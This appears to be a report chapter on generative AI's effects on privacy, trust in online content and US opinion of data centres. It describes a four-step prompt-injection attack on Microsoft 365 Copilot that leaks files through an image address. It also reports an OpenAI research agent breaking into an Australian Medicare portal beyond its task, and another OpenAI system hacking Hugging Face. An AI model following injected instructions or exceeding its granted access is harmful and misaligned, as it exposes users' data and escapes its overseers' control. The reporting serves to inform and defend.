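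There is much less evidence that one user's chat can appear in another user's answers. In January 2023 an Amazon lawyer warned colleagues not to give ChatGPT confidential material, and said its output had sometimes closely matched existing material. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two months earlier and had done nearly all of the model's training before then, so the resemblance probably came from public documents or good guessing.

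### Faults and shared links

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their sidebar. OpenAI traced the problem to open-source software that fetched stored data. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and went to the next person who used it. The same fault may have exposed the names, email addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

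Some leaks come from basic security mistakes. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported the problem, but outsiders can't know whether anyone else had already accessed it.

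Other users published their own chats without meaning to. A "share" button turns a conversation into a web page that anyone with the link can read. ChatGPT's version also had a tick box that let search engines list the page. In July 2025 Fast Company found about 4,500 such conversations through Google, some with enough detail to identify the writer. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and asked search engines to drop the pages. By then a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared chats, according to 404 Media. The following month Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, whose share button gave users no warning.

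These are small numbers beside the billions of prompts people were sending ChatGPT every day. The reporters described people discussing their mental health, work and relationships, but didn't trace a fraud or a sacking to any of the pages, which would have been hard to do.

### Can a model recite someone's phone number?

AI models can memorise passages from their training data and later reproduce them. In 2023 a team that included Google DeepMind researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped and produced text from its training data, including real people's contact details. The team extracted more than 10,000 passages with about $200 of queries.

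That experiment showed that such leaks can happen. Researchers have since mostly studied how common they are. The main difficulty is telling whether a model memorized the information or guessed it. If every email address at a company follows the pattern firstname.surname, for example, a model may well give Jane Smith's address correctly without ever having seen it.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested whether language models reproduce personal information from their training data in 32 languages. They gave models the 100 tokens that came immediately before an email address or phone number in the training data, then checked whether the models completed it. The largest model produced the right email address in 527 of about 49,000 attempts, or 1.08%. In the successful attempts, the prompt already revealed about 90% of the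 address on average, compared with 50% in the failures. When the researchers counted only prompts that revealed little of the address, the success rate fell to almost zero. Given a person's name instead of the original text, the same model produced the right email address 0.06% of the time.

These were fairly small, older open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and larger models tend to memorise more. Repetition also makes memorisation more likely, so a celebrity or an official whose details appear on hundreds of pages is at greater risk than these averages suggest.

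The same problem affects studies of ordinary text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages it had trained on and comparable ones it had not. The model completed the next ten tokens word for word in 7.5% of the passages from its training data and about 1.8% of the others, so roughly 24% of the apparent memorisation was just predictable writing. But failing to extract a passage doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored it. With a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers found that a passage from a book could show statistical signs of memorisation and still be so unlikely to appear in the output that no practical number of attempts would produce it.

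*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested how often three open models copy their training data, both in normal use and when someone tries to extract it. The study searched each model's entire training data for matches. With everyday sentences as prompts, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were a complete copy of training text at least 50 tokens long (about 37 words). In an extraction attack, where the prompt was the opening of a training document, the rate was 14 to 52 in 10,000. With no prompt or a single common word, the models often copied as much as they did under that attack, but the copied text was mostly software licences, code and templates.

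Authors and publishers have a stronger complaint about memorisation than private individuals do. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long stretches of some copyrighted books from commercial models, and a popular book appears in the training data many times. Memorisation has drawn a great deal of research attention, perhaps too much. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that the privacy risks are much wider, and the cases in the rest of this section support that.

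### Staff who paste in confidential files

An employee who pastes a document into a personal chatbot account sends it to an outside company under that company's consumer terms. In spring 2023, South Korean media reported that Samsung engineers had done this three times in 20 days, twice with program code and once with a recorded meeting they wanted written up. Samsung soon restricted such tools, as did many other employers.

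In March 2025 a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a state agency in New South Wales, Australia, uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows listing people who had applied for help after the 2022 floods. The agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* puts the number affected at 2,031 and lists names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information among the contents. The public learned of the breach more than six months later, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*.

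The agency has found no sign that any outsider except OpenAI saw the data, and thinks the risk of misuse is low. That seems right, because a file in one ChatGPT account isn't on the open internet. But the flood victims' data was still exposed without their consent.

The usual figures on how often private information leaks through AI tools come from companies that sell software to prevent it, and so benefit from high numbers. Cyberhaven, one of them, monitors what its customers' employees copy and paste. In 2023 it classed about 11% of what they put into ChatGPT as confidential, and in 2025 about 35% of the company data they put into AI tools as sensitive. Some of the rise may come from employers buying AI tools whose contracts protect the data, and putting sensitive data into those tools isn't necessarily a leak.

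### Agents that read mail or break into systems

An AI agent with access to someone's email reads messages from strangers. The model receives those messages and the owner's request as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can therefore send a message containing instructions for the agent, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

In June 2025 the firm Aim Security described a four-step attack that exploited such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files.

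1. The attacker emails an employee a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an unrelated question, and Copilot pulls in that email while looking for relevant material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential text from other files into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the text to the attacker's server.

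The employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so this was a demonstration, not a known theft. But fixing one path doesn't remove the underlying weakness, which matters more as people give agents access to more of their accounts.

Agents can also access things nobody intended them to, even when no attacker is involved. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

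| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public files |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
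| 15 September | They confirm the weakness |

The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or other personal information. OpenAI based this on its own review, but it is plausible for a site that publishes statistics. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

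No patient is known to have lost any privacy, but it is worrying that an agent with an ordinary research task broke into a government system, and that its developer took almost two months to notice and another month to tell anyone. Newsday reports that another OpenAI system hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test the same year, and that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself.

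### Courts and bankruptcies

A court can order a company to keep chats it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased or marked as temporary. The order covered most consumer accounts but not large business customers.

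OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. The court then ordered it to give the publishers' side 20 million past conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers may use the conversations only for the case. AI agents can sometimes re-identify people even after names are removed, but there is no public sign that anyone in the sample has been harmed.

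An AI company's bankruptcy can put its users' private conversations up for sale. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company held private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to users registered as minors. Children had told its "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The records also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

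The first bidder for Character.AI's platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before the company selected it, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The $10 million offer did not limit how the buyer could use or resell user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, notes that the privacy promises in the contract ended when the sale closed. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that the company had told users it would not sell their data.

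The objections seem to have had some effect. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that the same bidder won with an offer of over $32 million, and that the deal excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. The buyer does get adults' chats along with the platform. The company describes the sale as a way for people to keep using their accounts and "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

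The attorneys general had objected to the sale of any chats that users created as minors, but the announcement mentions excluding only the accounts of users who are currently under 18. The buyer therefore seems likely to receive conversations that a 19-year-old had at 16, as well as those of children who gave a false age. Nobody has yet shown that the sale has harmed a user, but the potential harm is unusually serious because the buyer would know who each user was and what they had confided.

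### Italy's ban and what became of it

The March 2023 fault set off the best-known regulatory case. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. Gupta's *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* estimates that the fault affected about 440 Italians. Beyond the fault itself, the Garante questioned whether OpenAI had any legal right to train on people's personal data. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to their data being used for training.

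Italy's ChatGPT ban let economists compare Italians, who suddenly lost the tool, with other Europeans, who kept it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first studied over 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Italians' output halved in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians turned to VPNs and similar tools that disguise a user's location. But when Kreitmeir and Raschky extended the study to more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

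The productivity results are too unstable to rely on much. The evidence that people turned to VPNs is more convincing, and it suggests that many users wanted to keep the tool even after their regulator had declared it a privacy risk. It doesn't show how many people stopped using the tool that month.

The Garante ended its investigation in December 2024 by fining OpenAI €15 million, the first fine in Europe over generative AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the regulator found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

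The court ruled that Italy was the wrong country to bring the charges, but it did not clear OpenAI of them, according to the reasoning published in May (PPC Land, 2026). Under EU law, a company with a European base answers mainly to the regulator in that country. OpenAI had no European base in 2023, but it had one in Ireland by the time the Garante reached its decision. The Irish regulator is now chiefly responsible for deciding whether OpenAI may train on Europeans' personal data without asking, more than three years after Italy raised the question.

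### What the privacy settings do

Providers have added controls since 2023. In April that year, days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI introduced a setting that keeps a user's chats out of training. Temporary chats followed. But Anthropic, which hadn't normally trained on consumers' chats, began asking users to allow it in August 2025. If they agree, it keeps their chats for up to five years; otherwise, it keeps them for 30 days. The table lists the controls as the companies described them in 2025.

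| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off training | Keeps future chats out of new models | The company still stores the chats, and existing models keep what they learned |
| Deleting a chat | Removes it from the account at once and from OpenAI's servers within 30 days | A court can order the company to keep it |
| Temporary chat | Keeps the chat out of the user's history and out of training | OpenAI keeps a copy for up to 30 days, Google for up to 72 hours |
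| Business account | The provider doesn't train on the data by default | Staff can still use personal accounts, and attackers can still trick an agent |

In Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert's 2024 survey of 3,270 British adults, most weekly chatbot users didn't know that companies could train on their data or that they could opt out. Cao and colleagues cite research in which users often wrongly assumed that opting out, or deleting a chat, removes what a model has already learned from their data. It is much less clear how many people opt out, but providers could settle this by publishing the share of accounts with training turned off.

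### What users want to be told

Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American users of generative AI between August and October 2025 about how they chose and used these tools. Privacy rarely decided what they adopted. Fourteen chose tools mainly by popularity, and ten of those took popularity as a sign of safety. One reasoned that if something went wrong with ChatGPT, it would go wrong for everybody. But popularity is a poor sign of safety, since the biggest service showed users the titles of strangers' chats and had its chats listed on Google.

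Doubts had more effect later on. Ten of the 21 said that not knowing how companies handled their data made it hard to protect themselves, and about half felt uneasy about using the tools for legal matters, work or unpublished writing. Three cut back or stopped using a tool for this reason. One of them, who had read about the ChatGPT conversations that appeared on Google, stopped signing in and kept to generic questions, which gave her more privacy but worse answers. Adoption surveys would still count her as a user, so privacy worries can limit how people use AI without reducing the number who use it. Some people who never use AI also give privacy as a reason.

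Fifteen participants had looked at companies' official documents, but 13 only skimmed them. One called the legal text "a smokescreen to confuse people", and two had an AI tool summarise it. Three doubted that the privacy switches worked as promised.

Nine participants wanted to know who else could see their data, especially unnamed third parties. Five asked what the tools store, train on or infer about them, and four wanted independent audits, one of whom compared them to organic food certification. Participants generally preferred a short summary before signing up and detailed controls afterwards. Eight suggested that changing a privacy setting should bring up a brief explanation of what it does.

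The sample is small and consists mostly of daily users recruited through a paid research site, so the counts don't represent the American public. One of the researchers works at Google, which would have to provide some of this information. Still, a company could meet most of the participants' requests with a page of plain English. An independent audit would cost more, but it is the only request that would help participants who no longer believe what the companies tell them.

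## Has generative AI made people trust online content less?

The web has far more AI-generated material than it did in 2022, and people often fail to recognise it. Surveys show little sign that this has made people trust online content less. Trust in news had already fallen a lot before ChatGPT was released and has fallen only slightly since, while Americans' trust in information on social media has hardly changed. There is better evidence for a narrower effect, in which people who expect fakes start to doubt real material.

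### How much of it is machine-made?

About a quarter of web pages contain text that AI wrote or edited, according to the largest count. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. The share rose from close to zero before 2022 to 24% by August 2026. It increased by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

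AI text appeared on 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English, and on 30% of .com pages but 6% of .gov and .edu ones. Small businesses, local organisations and personal sites that few others link to produced about four-fifths of the growth. The figure was 12% on the few hundred most-linked sites, which include Wikimedia. People probably visit those sites most, so the average page someone reads is less likely to contain AI text than the average page in the archive.

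Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an analysis for Pew, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. They used the same archive and one of the same detectors, so a threefold gap needs explaining. Most of it probably comes from how each team treated the detector's mistakes. A detector flags some human writing and misses some AI writing. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of human pages, catches 80% of AI pages, and flags 20% of a sample. The true share of AI pages then has to satisfy

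0.20 = 0.80 × share + 0.02 × (1 − share)

which gives 23%. If the detector catches only half of the AI pages, the same 20% implies 37.5%. Visokay and colleagues make a more elaborate version of this correction, and Pew reports the flagged share as it stands. Pew's detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, so its 10% looks like a floor. The higher estimate depends on how much AI text the detectors miss, which is hard to measure, and its narrow margin of error (22.9% to 24.4% for all pages) makes it look more certain than it is.

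The best AI detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a simple prompt. When a model had five samples of an author's work to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and 24% to 29% of the scientific writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), from the Becker Friedman Institute, also reports almost no errors for Pangram, with slightly more on short passages.

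AI detectors make errors that hardly matter in a count of five million pages but can still hurt an individual writer. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

The share is much higher among newly published articles, at about half. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and found that the share that was mainly AI-generated rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite is a marketing agency, but it published its error rates, which averaged below 2%. The plateau is compatible with the growth that Visokay and colleagues found, because they count every page in the archive, including shop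 and company pages, and old human-written pages keep dropping out of it. Established publishers use AI less. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI text in about 9%, mostly in smaller local papers.

Much of this material reaches almost nobody. Deezer, a French music-streaming service, received 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. By October 2026 it received nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer sells AI-detection software, so it gains from alarm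 about AI music, which makes the low streaming figure the more believable of the two.

Graphite says AI-generated articles largely don't show up in Google or ChatGPT, but they may reach more readers than that suggests. *RAG Collapse* (2026) classified 43% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 39% in January. The share ranged from 28% to 46% depending on the type of question, so the two results may differ because they were based on different kinds of questions. On social media, a June 2025 audit by the group AI Forensics found AI-generated material in about a quarter of the top Instagram and TikTok results for ordinary hashtags (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

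### Can people tell?

People usually can't tell AI-generated content from human-made content very well, though it depends on the material and on whether they have been warned. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies. Seventeen of them, with 2,285 participants, found no good evidence that people do better than chance. Six, with 916 participants, found that they do, with accuracy from 61% to 100%. In one study, people who knew that their chat partner might be a bot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had no warning, which is closer to ordinary browsing.

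Results for images conflict more sharply. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) showed 165 people pictures from a set of 120, and they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. But in the experiment behind *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), people judged portraits one at a time, and *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalysed the data from 1,667 of the participants and found that they recognised about 85% of the AI faces and 86% of the real ones. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, whereas the portraits came straight from two generators available in July 2025. Pavão's result is therefore a better guide to how well people detect fakes chosen because they look convincing.

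Suspicion of AI can lead viewers to doubt real video. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) mixed real footage with clips from three kinds of AI generation. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a written description. They also mistook 36% of the real footage for AI, and did so especially often with scenes of nature.

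Deezer's most quoted figure is that 97% of 9,000 people in a 2025 survey couldn't tell AI music from human music. They heard two AI songs and one human one. Guessing at random on each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate is worse than guessing. Either the AI songs sounded more human than the human one, or the pollsters counted "don't know" as a failure.

### Did trust fall, and when?

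If generative AI had damaged trust in general, long-running surveys should show trust falling faster after November 2022. The table uses the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, which covers dozens of countries, and American polls by Gallup and Pew.

| Share of adults who | Before ChatGPT | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust most news most of the time (Reuters Institute) | 44% (2021) | 40% |
| Worry about telling real news from fake online (Reuters Institute) | 58% (2021) | 58% |
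| Have a great deal or fair amount of trust in the mass media (Gallup) | 72% (1976), 34% (2022) | 28% |
| Have at least some trust in information from national news organisations (Pew) | 76% (2016), 58% (2021) | 56% |
| Have at least some trust in information from social media (Pew) | 34% (2016) | 37% |

Most of the decline came before generative AI. Pew's measure fell 18 points in the five years to 2021 and two points in the next four. Politics explains much of the earlier drop, since the share of Republicans who trusted national news organisations halved between 2016 and 2021. The Reuters Institute's 2021 figure was unusually high because trust rose during the pandemic. Gallup's six-point drop since 2022 is the best evidence in the table for an AI effect, but it continues a decades-long decline.

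These surveys mostly cover news, but AI material is most common on obscure websites and in social media feeds. Someone could trust the BBC as much as before but no longer believe holiday photos, product reviews or videos of animals. The questions about social media and about real and fake news come closest to measuring this, and the answers to both have changed little.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes that are easy to make also help people deny real evidence. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught out by a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". In September 2025 President Trump dismissed a video of objects being thrown from a White House window as probably AI-generated, although his press office had already confirmed it was real. He added that if something really bad happened,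 he might just have to blame AI.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording is fake, as judged by someone who knows nothing else about it. Suppose that out of 100 damaging recordings of politicians, 90 are genuine and 10 are fake. A politician in a genuine recording can then claim a 10% chance that it is fake. If many cameras attach a digital signature that forgers can't copy, and 80 of the 90 genuine recordings carry one, denying those 80 becomes pointless. But the unsigned recordings are now 10 genuine and 10 fake, so the dividend on them rises to 50%. Signing would help journalists with new cameras, but it would make a genuine recording from a witness with an old phone easier to deny.

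In practice, it matters how widespread people believe fakes to be, and whether they reason like this at all. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested for this reasoning in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022. Participants saw a report of a politician's scandal, and some then saw the politician dismiss it as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the report was in writing, but did little when there was a video. The experiments came before anyone could produce a realistic video from a sentence of text, so the protection that video gave may well have weakened.

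Political loyalty can affect whether people believe online content more than evidence or a denial does. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) looked at the 106 most-liked comments on a faked recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, apparently ordering attacks on civilians. Most commenters distrusted it, mainly because the story clashed with their politics. They would presumably have doubted a real recording for the same reason.

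In court, a denial can help a defendant even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who claims the voice on a recording is cloned. Judges at the International Criminal Court may reject the claim, but only after the prosecution has spent time and money answering it.

### What labels do

The usual remedy is to label AI content, but experiments suggest that labels also reduce trust in true material. In the research that *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews, labels on AI images made people less likely to believe the false claims those images illustrated. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found something similar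 for headlines. A label lowered trust even when the headline was true or a human had written it, because readers assumed that AI had produced the whole article.

The extra belief in unlabelled material is called the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even after researchers explain to participants how the labelling works. This is a serious problem for any platform that catches only some of its fakes, because labels on those can make the ones it misses more believable.

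AI labels apparently have less effect on people's opinions than on their trust. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. The argument was about equally persuasive in all three groups. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labelled news seemed less accurate and readers were somewhat less interested in the policy it described, but their support for the policy and their worry about misinformation didn't change.

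### The Grok scandal and the labelling laws

The biggest deepfake scandal of 2026 was over sexualised images and had little to do with deception. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women, and some of children, to make them appear nearly naked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited image editing to paying users, then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. The European Commission and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened formal investigations in January.

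A label would not have helped the victims, because the requests were public and everyone who saw those images could work out that they were fake. Labelling laws address a different harm, which is deception. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks in their generators' output. Systems already on sale were given four more months to comply. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, meaning realistic content that a viewer could take for authentic, must also visibly disclose it. The law exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover much of what appears on social media. The EU's Digital Services Act fills some of that gap by listing prominent labels among the measures very large platforms can take against serious risks, but it doesn't strictly require them.

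China's rules go further. Since September 2025, companies there have had to add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data to AI-generated content. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If they don't find one but detect signs of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. Users may not remove the labels.

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well platforms label AI content in Europe. They collected 10,722 posts on politically or socially sensitive subjects from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and had experts examine 500 of them. Only 33% of the deepfakes the experts found carried a label from the platform, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers then uploaded new content from ten AI tools, with the standard machine-readable marks intact. The platforms labelled 61% of it but often removed the marks, so clips that people downloaded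 and reposted would no longer carry them. These results are still better than those of earlier audits, in which most labels came from the people posting.

### Do audiences and firms avoid AI content?

People avoid AI content less than they say they want to. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports on a second survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 80% wanted labels on AI music and 41% of streaming users wanted to filter it out, down from 45% the year before. Three-quarters (74%) believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one such track. If the survey respondents and the new Deezer users are alike, at least 31% of listeners have AI music without knowing it. Deezer plans to let users switch off AI music in search by the end of 2026, and the number who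 do so will be better evidence of what people want than another survey.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Meta identified accounts that posted mostly AI images and showed them less often to new and occasional users. After six weeks, views among occasional users had risen by 0.21%. Given the size of Meta's audience, that is a real effect, but a tiny one. Meta also left out accounts that already got a lot of engagement, so the result shows only that people slightly prefer other posts to AI content that wasn't already popular.

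The main risk for a firm is disclosing that it uses AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, described in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), and found that people who disclosed using AI lost trust, whether or not others already suspected them of it. In another study, cited in *Unspectacular Feed*, detailed notes about AI use in news articles led readers to check sources more but made them less willing to subscribe, even though they said they liked the detail. Newspapers seem to avoid disclosure for this reason. When researchers checked 200 newspaper articles that a detector had flagged, 94% of the publishers had no disclosure of AI use.

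Some companies may have cut back on AI-written articles for commercial reasons. Graphite suspects that the AI share of new articles stopped growing because marketers found that such articles do badly in search results, though it hasn't tested this. Commercial sites as a whole show no sign of cutting back, as the share of .com pages with AI text rose from 7% in early 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

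## How has public opinion changed, and what drives it?

Americans turned sharply against data centres between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, while their opinion of AI barely moved. Most opponents cite electricity, water or the effect on their neighbourhood, and a smaller group mentions AI. People who dislike AI are more likely to oppose a data centre, but that group hasn't grown enough to explain such a fast change.

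### The rise in opposition

Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, has asked registered voters four times in a year whether they would support or oppose a data centre near where they live. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August, when the sample was 2,045. Some reports put the change in opinion at 33 points, which is the rise in opposition over the year. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* puts it at 49 points, which is the fall in net support (supporters minus opponents) up to May, a measure that counts twice anyone who switched sides.

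The figures in POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* are lower but have also risen, as have those from the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Change Research.

| Pollster | Where the data centre would be | Opposed, first poll | Opposed, latest poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Near where you live | 42% (Aug. 2025) | 75% (Aug. 2026) |
| Change Research | Local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
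| POLITICO | Within three miles of home | 28% (Jan. 2026) | 50% (Oct. 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Your area | 49% (Feb.–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Rasmussen Reports | Your community | 52% (July 2026) | 57% (Nov. 2026) |

Rasmussen's rise is only slightly more than chance could produce with samples of about 1,000, but the other four rises are far too large to be explained by chance. Heatmap's results suggest that the steepest part of the increase is over, since opposition rose about 20 points between February and May but only four or five in the next three months.

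### Why polls taken weeks apart disagree

In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* put opposition at 71%, about six weeks after POLITICO had found 28%. Opinion didn't move 43 points in that time, and part of the gap comes from the answer options. POLITICO's poll let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 36% did, according to *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026). Nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. Counting only people who took a side, opposition was 43% in POLITICO's poll and 72% in Gallup's, which removes about a third of the gap.

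Leaving out undecided respondents can also reverse a comparison between polls. Annenberg found 61% opposed, while Heatmap found 71% in May. But a quarter of Annenberg's respondents chose the middle option, and among those who took a side, opposition was 81% in Annenberg's poll and 77% in Heatmap's.

More people also oppose data centres when the site is closer to home. In April 2026, Change Research asked the same 2,702 voters about three locations, and 53% opposed building data centres across the country, 65% in their local area, and 73–74% on property near their home. Distance can't explain the gap between Gallup and POLITICO, though, because POLITICO asked about a distance of three miles, which is closer than Gallup's "your area", and still found less opposition.

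Pollsters also describe data centres differently. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) described them to respondents in May as powering the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth and streaming. It found 49% in favour of one in their community and 40% against. Heatmap found 71% against in the same month.

Two YouGov polls taken a month apart show how much the way data centres are described can affect support for them. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025 that covered jobs and economic growth as well as prices and pollution. Data centres averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). In December, for *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (2026), Clark and Halsey told 2,247 voters that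 a Microsoft site had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 GWh of electricity in one month, then asked about having a very large data centre in their area. More than 60% opposed it.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO, January | 2,093 adults | 28% | 37% | 43% |
| Gallup, March | Adults | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research, April (local area) | 2,702 registered voters | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
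| Napolitan News Service, May | 1,000 registered voters | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Milltown Partners for Axios, May | 6,872 registered voters | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Heatmap, May | Registered voters | 71% | 21% | 77% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 adults | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Rasmussen Reports, November | 1,045 likely voters | 57% | 35% | 62% |

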